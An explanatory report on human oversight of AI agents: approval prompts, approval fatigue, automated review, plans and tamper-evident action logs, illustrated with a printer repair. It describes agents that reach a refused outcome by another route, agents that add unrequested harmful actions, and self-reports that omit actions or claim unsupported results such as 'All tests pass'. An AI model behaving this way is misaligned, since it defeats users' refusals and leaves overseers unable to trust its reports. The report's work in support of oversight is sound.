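Some of the flaws were hard for a layperson to see. For instance, the rule that each step may contain only one action came from the study's own tutorial. The three flawed plans were also for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from that of risk. A newer model would write fewer flawed plans, though the remaining flaws may look just as plausible. Being able to refuse a change probably helps a bookkeeper more than being able to rewrite it, because striking out D takes no technical skill.

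### Agreement without understanding

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better layout helps people understand what they accept. Consent is demonstrably informed when whoever asks for it can show that the person understood the important terms and didn't just click "I agree". The experiment randomly assigned each of 293 American parents one of six versions of a privacy policy for a children's learning app. Everyone had to scroll through the same full text, roughly a thousand words long, then answer six questions from memory. Five correct answers counted as a pass.

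| Version | Passed at first attempt | Median time on the policy | Called the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlights with plain-language notes | 20.8% | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
| Highlights, in six timed sections | 30.6% | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
| Highlights and notes, in six timed sections | 14.5% | 51 seconds | 43.6% |
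| Plain text, then a timed slide summary | 41.7% | 70 seconds | 31.2% |

The slide summary did best but added about a minute of reading. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, no version reliably beat plain text. The slide summary also showed people the key terms twice, so repetition may explain its lead. The plain-language notes made little difference at the first attempt.

In the three versions with notes or slides, parents who failed the quiz had to review the material and try again. Of the 113 who retook the quiz, 75 improved, although they were answering the same questions. The extra review and quiz may also explain why more people in these groups called the process a burden.

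In the other three versions, parents could consent regardless of their score. Of the 110 parents who failed, 107 consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Across all six versions, about 85% of parents said they understood the terms.

The decision in the study was hypothetical, and a privacy policy is much longer than a printer plan. Of the 1,207 people who began the study, 914 did not finish, and most of them left near the start. Despite these limitations, a vendor should not treat a click under a plan as evidence that the user understood it.

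### Testing a plan

A vendor can get better evidence by hiding the plan and asking the reader what will be different afterwards and how they would reverse it. For D, a good answer to the first question is that anyone on the Wi-Fi could open the clients' scans. "The scanner will work" is not enough. For E, the reader should know that only a backup would bring the files back.

Asking users whether they understand a plan does not establish that they do. In their main experiment, Felder and colleagues had 16 people with software experience review one plan in WAYPOINT and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Fifteen said WAYPOINT gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly. Two of the questions were about the existing code, so the quiz could have missed a real gain in understanding the plan.

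Vendors should run the test with people who resemble their customers. They should also plant an unnecessary change such as D in some plans and count how many readers catch it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, and how much time and mental effort this takes. In a household or small firm, a relative or the IT provider can ask the owner the two questions by phone before the owner agrees. If the owner can't answer them, the change can wait.

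### Extra time and false comfort

In Felder and colleagues' experiment, reviewing and revising a plan took longer with WAYPOINT, averaging 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2 minutes without it, including the agent's revision time. Participants used some of the extra time well. They made 20 requests for tests or other evidence with WAYPOINT and 6 without it, and they corrected or added required behaviour 15 times with it and 7 times without it.

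Few people would spend another ten minutes on a printer, but the rewritten plan takes about one minute to read. An agent can skip the plan for small changes, such as brightening the screen. Some participants likewise preferred WAYPOINT for large changes and a faster method for small ones.

A more serious objection is that a clear plan can give users false confidence. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three studies, twelve people used a redesigned summary of requirements and assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. WAYPOINT also made people more willing to let the agent proceed, without a measured gain in understanding. If the agent wrongly listed D as needed, a clear plan could make the owner more willing to approve it.

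Without a plan, though, the owner might never learn of D, whereas a plan lists it on its own line, where the owner or the IT provider can question it. This helps when the agent describes the change honestly and correctly, but much less when the stated reason is plausible but wrong. The owner should therefore set the "never" rules first and use the plan for changes those rules don't cover.

### When the agent departs from the plan

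Accepting a plan does not in itself restrict the agent. WAYPOINT only instructs the agent to follow the accepted plan, and agents in the experiment did not carry out everything participants added to their plans.

A program outside the agent could hold it to the printer plan by allowing actions that match the approved changes and blocking the rest. The program would need each approved change in a form it can compare with the agent's actions, specifying the setting, the network, and the old and new values. This is feasible if the agent uses a separate tool for each setting, but much harder if the agent does everything by running commands, as a coding agent does.

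An agent may need to depart from the approved plan. For example, if Windows can't find a driver for the printer, the agent may need to download one, which the owner has not agreed to. The agent should then stop and show only what differs from the approved plan, as several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wished. Felder and colleagues also call for renewed approval when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. If nothing outside the agent enforces that pause, the plan does not guarantee what the agent will do, and the owner or the IT provider has to check the settings afterwards.

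## Getting approval that reflects a real decision

When a rule or plan leaves the decision about a change to the user, the agent shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. Clicking "Allow" starts the action even if the user has not understood it. For approval to be informed, the user has to know what the agent is about to do, what effects it will have and what the alternative is, and has to be ready to refuse a bad request.

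An owner would almost certainly refuse change D if they knew that it would expose clients' scans and that typing a password into the printer once would work instead. A click on "Allow" therefore suggests that the owner was not aware of at least one of these facts, whatever the click's legal effect.

A single click doesn't show how much a person understood. But researchers can hide a bad request among ordinary ones and count how many people refuse it, as several did in 2026.

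### Permission screens before agents

Getting approval that reflects a real decision was already difficult before AI agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) cite three earlier studies of the problem. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users noticed or understood the permission screen that appeared when they installed an app. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings was a little more hopeful, because it found that a warning's design strongly affected how well it worked.

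Those Android screens appeared once, at installation. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so it keeps asking for approval, and many of its requests concern a particular command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, point out that the user must then judge both what the command will do and whether it belongs to the task.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. The best-known figures on it come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%.

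A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval, since most commands are harmless and deserve to be approved. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. A more informative comparison is that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of individual requests. The rejected plans may include many that users only wanted revised, because a user who wants changes can choose "No, keep planning". Even so, people seem to engage more with one decision about a whole job than with a stream of small ones.

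Many users have set their agents to skip some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval.

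In 31 of the 290 reports, including a few of those 80, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Even a rested, careful user seeing their first such prompt would have to guess what the command would do, so rest doesn't fix this problem.

### An experiment with a planted command

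To test whether people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a prepared test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

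The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 (89%). The automated review blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Both missed 110 commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Automated review did as well late in a session as it did early.

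The size of the gap is hard to dismiss, but the experiment has several weaknesses:

- Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the result in the article announcing that the product would become the default. If the planted commands resembled those its reviewer is built to block, the comparison flatters the reviewer.
- The testers had nothing of their own to lose. People may look harder at a command that could erase their own photos. Then again, people who know they are under evaluation often take more care than usual.
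- The article does not give the share of harmless commands that each side refused in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, Anthropic found that automated review wrongly blocked 0.4%.
- Anthropic does not state whether it assigned the timing of the planted command at random. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect who was left at that point.

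The experiment also concerned coding, and its prompts showed commands. Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions, refused about 60% of the overreaching actions when they approved each action separately. They answered few prompts, and many of those prompts involved overreach, so the wording can't fully explain the refusals. But people evidently do refuse actions when they understand what they are being asked to approve.

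In its other comparison, from May to June 2026, Anthropic examined real work sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm grade of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

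These percentages don't measure the risk in an ordinary session, because the sample included only sessions that the monitoring had flagged. Automated review was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from other users and done different work. If the monitoring flagged their sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower even if automated review made no one safer. The result agrees with the experiment, but I doubt it would persuade a sceptic by itself.

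### Spending attention where it counts

If attention runs down with use, every unnecessary prompt leaves less of it for later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two safeguards. One shows a person five requests, and the person reads each carefully. The other shows hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the person approves a harmful one out of habit. The second safeguard has the worse outcome even though it involves more human oversight. This argument concerns how to ration attention and doesn't establish how many prompts a particular person can answer well.

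When an agent repairs a printer, removing it and adding it again may take a dozen small steps. Prompting for each one would waste the owner's attention and get them into the habit of clicking "Allow" before they reach change D. A single prompt for the whole of change A would be better, and no prompt at all would be better still.

People can approve fewer actions and still oversee an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents run without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users have shifted their attention from approval prompts to the agent's work. A bookkeeper would struggle to do the same, because noticing that a repair is going wrong takes some knowledge of computers.

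### What practitioners report

Even people with that knowledge say they don't always read permission requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

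People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse. The sample was made up of volunteers from professional networks and social media. It doesn't represent households and may over-represent people with strong views on permissions.

The answers are more useful as a guide to what makes people check a request carefully. About three-quarters said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. More than half would never grant administrator access. One interviewee would be "very, very extremely careful" about installing drivers or changing system settings, and would probably make the change by hand. Change D has all of these warning signs, but only someone who recognises it as a security change will notice them.

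Familiarity and hurry had the opposite effect. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another often approved them in a rush to finish something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a settled preference. This complicates Yan's suggestion that an agent could propose a standing rule after a run of identical answers, since the user may have just been tired. The agent would need to explain the proposed rule separately, when the user isn't busy, and make it easy to say no.

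### A prompt built around consequences

Some requests look harmless because the harm comes from earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the full invoice rows. Similarly, change D exposes the scans only in combination with changes B and C.

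Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and published a test of it in November 2026. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each person one of four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests were legitimate, and half violated the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

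| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with exact details such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
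| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two screens contained the same facts, but the ledger also linked the earlier steps to the pending one and stated their combined effect in a short passage above the buttons. So most of the improvement, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

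The ledger gave people better information, but they spent about twice as long on each decision as they did with the short description, found it more demanding, and turned down slightly more legitimate requests. Those drawbacks are acceptable for a few decisions about clients' papers, but not for adjusting the brightness of a screen.

The ledger also didn't help in the hardest cases, where a breach depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the ledger or the plain log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for such chains. They also warn that half the requests in their study were bad, whereas in ordinary use bad requests are rare and the main danger is approving out of habit. A session of 12 decisions couldn't show whether the ledger still works after 200.

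All the statements participants read were correct, but in real use software has to work out the consequence first. In a separate test without participants, the monitor behind the ledger raised an alert for 107 of 120 breaches, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. A confident mistake may leave a reader who trusts the screen worse off than no statement would, and Hossain and colleagues want the next study to include deliberately wrong summaries.

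### The prompt for change D

The ledger rests on four design principles, and each would change what the owner sees before D.

First, the approval prompt can restate the user's intent in the user's own words. In the printer example, the owner asked only for a working printer, so the prompt has no restriction to quote. If the owner adds "and keep clients' scans private" to the request, the software can check changes against that restriction, and so can the owner when later asked to approve them.

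The second is to tie the approval to the exact action, with the details taken from the system's record rather than the agent's description. If those details change after the owner approves, the agent needs a new approval.

The prompt should also state the combined effect of the changes. "Turn off password-protected sharing" describes only one setting, but the owner has to judge what that change does together with B and C.

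Finally, the owner must be able to check each claim, so the prompt should let them open the entries for B and C with one click. It should also state anything the software can't determine, such as whether the laptop is set to trust the owner's home Wi-Fi.

The four principles leave out the alternative, without which the owner may assume that refusing D means no scanner. Salerno and colleagues would also have prompts show whether the user can reverse an action. With both added, the prompt might read:

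> You asked for a working printer and said: "keep clients' scans private."
>
> The agent wants to turn password-protected sharing from on to off, for all networks.
>
> This laptop is already visible on the office Wi-Fi, and its scan folder is already shared (see both changes). After this change, anyone on that Wi-Fi could open your clients' scans without a password. We could not check your home Wi-Fi.
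>
> You can turn the protection back on, but you cannot take back scans that someone has copied.
>
> If you refuse, you can enter a user name and password on the printer once, and scanning will work.
>
> Refuse / Allow this once

Nobody has tested this wording. The monitor in the study traced where files came from, but for D it would need information about how three Windows settings interact. A vendor could write rules for such interactions by hand, covering the few dozen settings that protect a computer, because these settings change far less often than users' files.

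### What a refusal covers

If the owner clicks "Refuse", the agent still has to fix the scanner and may look for another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, but an agent that is refused D and then puts the scans behind a public web link defeats the purpose of the refusal, even though it never did D.

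Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to refuse either one action or a whole approach. OpenAI has built something like this into its automated review. *Auto-review* explains that when the reviewer denies a request, Codex is instructed not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround and to continue only with a materially safer alternative.

A user can partly achieve this by stating the reason along with the refusal: "Don't give anyone access to the scans without a password, by any method." In Claude Code, the automated reviewer can block later actions because of such a statement. But it finds the statement by rereading the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that the statement can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a settings rule that denies the action.

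### Automated review becomes the default

In 2026 Anthropic went further in response to approval fatigue and stopped making manual approval the default. It introduced automated review, which it calls auto mode, as a research preview for teams on 24 March and released it to all Claude Code users on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set another default. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would also start in auto mode from the next week, which brought automated review to people who had never used a command line.

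The reviewer is a separate model. In the first design Anthropic described, it makes a quick check that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The agent can read files and edit them inside the working folder without review. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual prompts. Users of automated review therefore see few prompts, and those they do see tend to be difficult.

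According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, automated review is becoming the default for office tasks on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise customers start with manual approval. The user can switch back to manual approval at any time, or set an individual tool, such as one that sends email, to "Always ask". That setting covers only the chosen tool, so the agent may still be able to reach the same information through another tool.

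Other vendors have kept the person as the starting point:

| Product | Starting point in autumn 2026 | How the user can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Automated review | Switch to manual approval |
| Claude Cowork | Automated review on most paid plans, as the change reaches them | Switch to manual approval, or set a tool to "Always ask" |
| ChatGPT desktop app | The user approves internet access and work outside the current workspace | Enable automated review or full access in the settings, then select it |
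| Copilot in Microsoft's code editor | The user answers confirmation dialogs where the settings require them | Choose a level that approves every action |

The ChatGPT entry follows OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, which recommends asking for approval for most tasks. For the code editor, Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* likewise recommends the default dialogs for beginners and sensitive work. On the Windows desktop, Microsoft says only that Copilot Actions "might request additional user approval" for sensitive actions or important decisions, which gives a household little assurance of being asked.

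The difference between the companies is smaller than it appears in the table. OpenAI's default lets the agent do most things inside its workspace without asking. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside that boundary. With automated review switched on, the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to do four of those seven, and a person was asked about the remaining three.

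### How good the case for automated review is

Without automated review, few users check each command carefully. Most are tired of repeated prompts or have switched them off. Trębacz and colleagues make the same argument for OpenAI, where they found that a sizeable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with "python". A model doesn't get tired, and it gives users who can't read the command in the prompt a check they effectively didn't have.

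Automated reviewers still miss some actions that users don't want. Anthropic tested an early version of its reviewer on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of the same kind. Both companies say their reviewers offer no guarantees, and Anthropic says its reviewer does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

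The kind of mistake matters more to the bookkeeper than the rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but took something in the conversation as permission without checking whether it covered the action. It could likewise mistake "Make the printer work again, scanning included" for permission for D. The reviewer's rules point towards blocking D, which weakens security, and E, which destroys files that existed before the session. Anthropic has published no test of this on an office laptop, so it is unknown whether the reviewer would block them there.

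The main weakness in extending automated review to everyone is that the data in Anthropic's August article apply, as the company notes, specifically to Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can inspect what an agent has changed, so they can often undo an action that the review missed. A small firm may have no backup and nobody who would notice the change. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer agents that run for hours without stopping, and it advertises the extra output alongside the safety figures.

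Automated review also takes away a chance for owners to learn what is happening on their computers. An owner who never receives a prompt about C may not know that the laptop shares a folder. This loss may be small, since the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands can't have learned much from their prompts either. On present evidence, automated review is a better default than a long series of technical prompts, but no one has yet compared it with a few well-written ones.

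### Changes that should still reach a person

A model can handle the routine actions while a person decides the few that matter. Vendors already reserve some actions for the user. Claude Cowork won't permanently delete files until the user clicks "Allow". Anthropic's browser extension requires explicit permission in every mode before it changes permission settings, grants authorisations or enters sensitive information on a website. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* rules out purchases, permanent deletion and changes to system files altogether. Even with OpenAI's automated review switched on, the user must approve the agent's use of other apps on the computer.

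These lists suit browsing and office work, and they don't include network sharing. During a computer repair, the agent should ask a person before doing anything the owner might want to list under "never", such as permanent deletion or turning off a firewall, if the owner has set no rule for it. It should also ask before making any change that exposes other people's information, sends a message in the user's name or gives the agent itself more access.

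A person should also decide when the reviewer lacks the evidence to judge. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to the user and stating which fact is missing, instead of silently blocking them. In their tests with incomplete records, blocking every uncertain case cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent finished to 76.7%.

For the printer, the agent therefore needs at most three prompts. Change A can run under automated review. B and C belong in one prompt, because the owner needs to see their joint effect, and the agent can show it at the start, while the owner is still paying attention. If the owner hasn't put D and E under "never", each needs its own prompt, with "Refuse" as easy to click as "Allow".

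Someone other than the person who gave the agent a task can approve the changes it proposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever oversees an agent should have the expertise to judge its work and should not benefit from approving it. A five-person firm can't set up a review department, but it can forward an approval prompt to its IT provider. An owner waiting to print a client's tax return has a strong incentive to click "Allow", which the IT provider doesn't share.

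## Keeping a record of what was done

Weeks after the owner clicked "Allow", someone may need to know what the agent did. An agent's work can leave three records. The plan lists the changes the agent intended to make. The action log, written by the system rather than the agent, lists the actions that were executed. The self-report is the agent's own prose account of what it did, and is usually the last message the user reads.

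Suppose a client finds other people's papers in the scan folder. The owner blames the agent for turning off password-protected sharing (change D), and the vendor suggests that somebody in the office did it. Only the log can show whether the agent made the change, provided that the agent could neither write to the log nor act without leaving an entry. The plan can't show this, because agents drop planned steps and add new ones, and the self-report can't, because the same model that chose the actions also wrote the report.

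### How much a self-report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the three records in 5,851 sessions that real software developers ran with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The logs held 355,942 tool calls, which are single operations such as opening a file or running a command. A language model split each final report into separate claims. Simple rules and a second model step then matched the claims to entries in the log.

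The main measure is omission, the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

In an invented example, an agent is setting up an office printer to send scans to the owner's laptop. The plan was for the owner to type a user name and password into the printer. When the first test scan failed, the agent instead asked for permission to turn off password-protected sharing, and the owner agreed. The agent then reported: "I removed the office printer and added it again, turned on file and printer sharing so that scans can reach this laptop, and printed a test page."

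| Action in the log | In the self-report? |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the printer's status | No |
| 2. Read the Wi-Fi setting | No |
| 3. Read the sharing settings | No |
| 4. Remove the printer | Yes |
| 5. Add the printer again | Yes |
| 6. Switch the office Wi-Fi to private | No |
| 7. Turn on file and printer sharing | Yes |
| 8. Look for a test scan (none has arrived) | No |
| 9. Read the error message | No |
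| 10. Turn off password-protected sharing | No |
| 11. Look for a second test scan (it has arrived) | No |
| 12. Print a test page | Yes |

The report refers to four of the twelve actions, so omission is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. If we count only the five actions that changed something (4, 5, 6, 7 and 10), omission is 1 − 3/5, or 0.40. The owner would not learn about D from the report, even though everything in it is true and both figures look acceptable. The measure gives every action the same weight, so a missing security change counts the same as a missing status check.

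In the study, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the actions in a session, across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log. This figure makes the reports look worse than they are, because few users would want to read about every action and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. "I updated twelve files" would count as one action. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so the report could cover at most 7% of the actions.

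The researchers also gave a model the report alone and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Its average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The score also depends on the length of the list, since a flawless list of four actions out of 59 would score only 0.13. It is not known how much a person could work out from the same reports.

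A bigger worry for users is that they can't pick out the sessions that need checking by looking for short reports. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's work.

Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but its log showed no upload. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no reliable rate for such claims. They used a model to check the claims, but its verdicts agreed poorly with hand coding and tended to favor the agent's account, so they drew no conclusions from them. On a repair job, a similar claim would be "Scanning works" from an agent that never checked whether a scan had been produced.

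### When the report follows the plan instead

Agents in the study dropped an average of 28% of the steps they had planned, so the researchers tested whether each report was closer to the plan or to the log by comparing the order of action types. Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, reports were not generally closer to the plan. The typical report was equally close to both, and 39% were closer to the plan.

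When the agent carried out its whole plan in order, its report was usually closer to the log than to the plan. The further the agent departed from the plan, the closer the report tended to be to the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match). This relationship held after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the three records.

For the printer, such a report might be "I set up scanning as planned". The owner would think the printer now logs in with a password, when in fact the laptop no longer requires one. The owner therefore needs the log most when the agent has improvised, because the report is least useful then.

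The result doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone, or that they misreported outcomes. The measure is also coarse, because a report with four claims can receive only a few different scores. All the sessions involved programming, so reports on repairs to home computers could be better or worse. The researchers considered two collections of other computer tasks but used neither; one had no text from the agent to compare with its actions.

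### What a log entry needs

A useful entry has to answer the questions people ask after something has gone wrong. For D it could look like this:

| Field | Technical entry for change D | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and order | 24 November 2026, 09:41:07, action 10 | Did this happen before or after the failed scan? |
| Account and program | OFFICE-LAPTOP\owner, administrator rights, process started by the agent | Was it the agent or a person? |
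| Exact action | Enable the Guest account; set EveryoneIncludesAnonymous | What ran? |
| Old and new value | Guest from disabled to enabled; EveryoneIncludesAnonymous from 0 to 1 | What was the setting before? |
| Request | "Make the printer work from the laptop again" | What was it for? |
| Approval | Owner, "Allow this once", 09:40:52 | Who or what let it run? |
| Result | Both new values confirmed by reading them back | Did it work? |
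| Undo step | Disable Guest; set EveryoneIncludesAnonymous to 0 | How can someone reverse it? |

A log entry has to name the program that started a command as well as the account the command ran under, because the account alone can be misleading. When a program in a standard account needs administrator rights and somebody types an administrator's password, Windows runs the command under the administrator's account. An agent with its own account could therefore appear in the log as the owner when it makes the most sensitive changes.

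The owner needs the same entry in plain words:

> On Tuesday 24 November at 9:41, the agent turned off password-protected sharing on this laptop, for all networks. Before that, it was on. You had asked the agent to make the printer work, and you clicked "Allow this once" at 9:40. Windows confirmed the change. While the protection is off, people on the same network may be able to open your shared folders without a password. You can turn it back on in Settings > Network & internet > Advanced network settings > Advanced sharing settings > All networks.

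Software should fill in this text from the log's fields, using wording the vendor has prepared for each setting. If the agent writes the text freely, it becomes another of the agent's own accounts of what it did.

Existing products come fairly close. According to Anthropic's reference for Claude Cowork's exported events, the record of each completed action includes the time, a sequence number, the account, the tool and its inputs, and whether the action succeeded. It also shows whether the user allowed the action once or it ran under a lasting permission, and an identifier links the action to the request that prompted it. The documented fields don't include the setting's old value or an undo step. The export also cuts any single piece of text after 512 characters, so it could lose the end of a long command.

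A success mark usually means only that the command ran without an error. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant used an agent to order a pizza with side dishes. The agent's running record listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A settings log should therefore record the result found by checking the computer after the change, as the entry for D does.

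### Reading the log

People can miss a mistake even when the record is detailed. The twelve participants in that first study, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents, found the record long and repetitive. Excluding runs that hit technical trouble or ran out of time, 16 of 31 attempts at the three set tasks ended with a wrong result. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the share of wrong results may be lower in everyday use.

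Their redesigned display, described earlier, seems to have raised confidence more than accuracy. Accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, while people who missed an error were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than with the old display. The study had twelve participants, so neither figure is precise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that step-by-step descriptions and summaries can create "an illusion of accountability".

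Those participants were checking answers to questions, whereas an owner with an exposed folder is looking for something specific. A log can make the search much easier by hiding actions that only read something and showing which changes are still in force. In the printer session, this would cut twelve entries to four: the re-added printer, the private Wi-Fi, the file sharing and the missing password check. Security changes should come first in the list, for the same reason they come first in the plan.

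### Detecting a changed entry

A log is weak evidence if the person who benefits from changing it can do so unnoticed. A tamper-evident log is designed to make later changes detectable, usually with a hash chain. This relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but even a tiny edit changes it, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

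Here is a chain of three entries. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File and printer sharing: off to on | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Password-protected sharing: on to off | 7c1e | a94d |
| 3 | Test scan has arrived | a94d | 52f0 |

The logging software builds and protects the chain in four steps:

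1. It joins the text of entry 1 to an agreed starting value, 0000, and calculates 7c1e.
2. It joins entry 2 to 7c1e and calculates a94d.
3. It joins entry 3 to a94d and calculates 52f0.
4. It sends 52f0 to somebody outside the dispute, such as the IT provider.

If somebody edits entry 2 to make it look as if password protection stayed on, the new text gives the fingerprint d316 instead of a94d, so a check of the log fails at that entry. If the forger replaces a94d with d316, the check fails at entry 3, which depends on a94d. The forger can recalculate entry 3 as well, but then the chain ends in 0b8f, which doesn't match the IT provider's copy of the original final fingerprint, 52f0.

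Without an outside copy of the last fingerprint, nobody could detect a forger who recalculates the whole chain. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a shorter chain that passes every internal check. Someone with no stake in what the log shows must therefore hold the copy. If the vendor keeps both the log and the only copy of the fingerprint, a customer in a dispute with the vendor has to trust the vendor's own record.

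The chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when it was written, because a false entry also gets a valid fingerprint. It can't reveal an action that never reached the logging software or a computer clock that was wrong, and it can't show that the person who clicked "Allow" understood the request. The owner also needs a backup of the log, because the chain can help detect an alteration but can't restore the original text.

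### What Windows could record by late 2026

Microsoft adopts both of these ideas as principles in its support page on experimental agentic features. An agent's actions must be observable and "distinguishable from those taken by a user". Agents must also be able to produce logs, and Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log".

Microsoft has made more progress on distinguishing agents from users. *Ignite 2025* (Microsoft, 2025) introduced an identifier for agents, separate from the user's, so that an administrator could audit each action. Microsoft (2025) also promised IT administrators that they could track agent accounts' activity with familiar event-log tools. Microsoft says that when an agent runs in its own contained session, Windows attributes everything the agent does there to the agent's identity.

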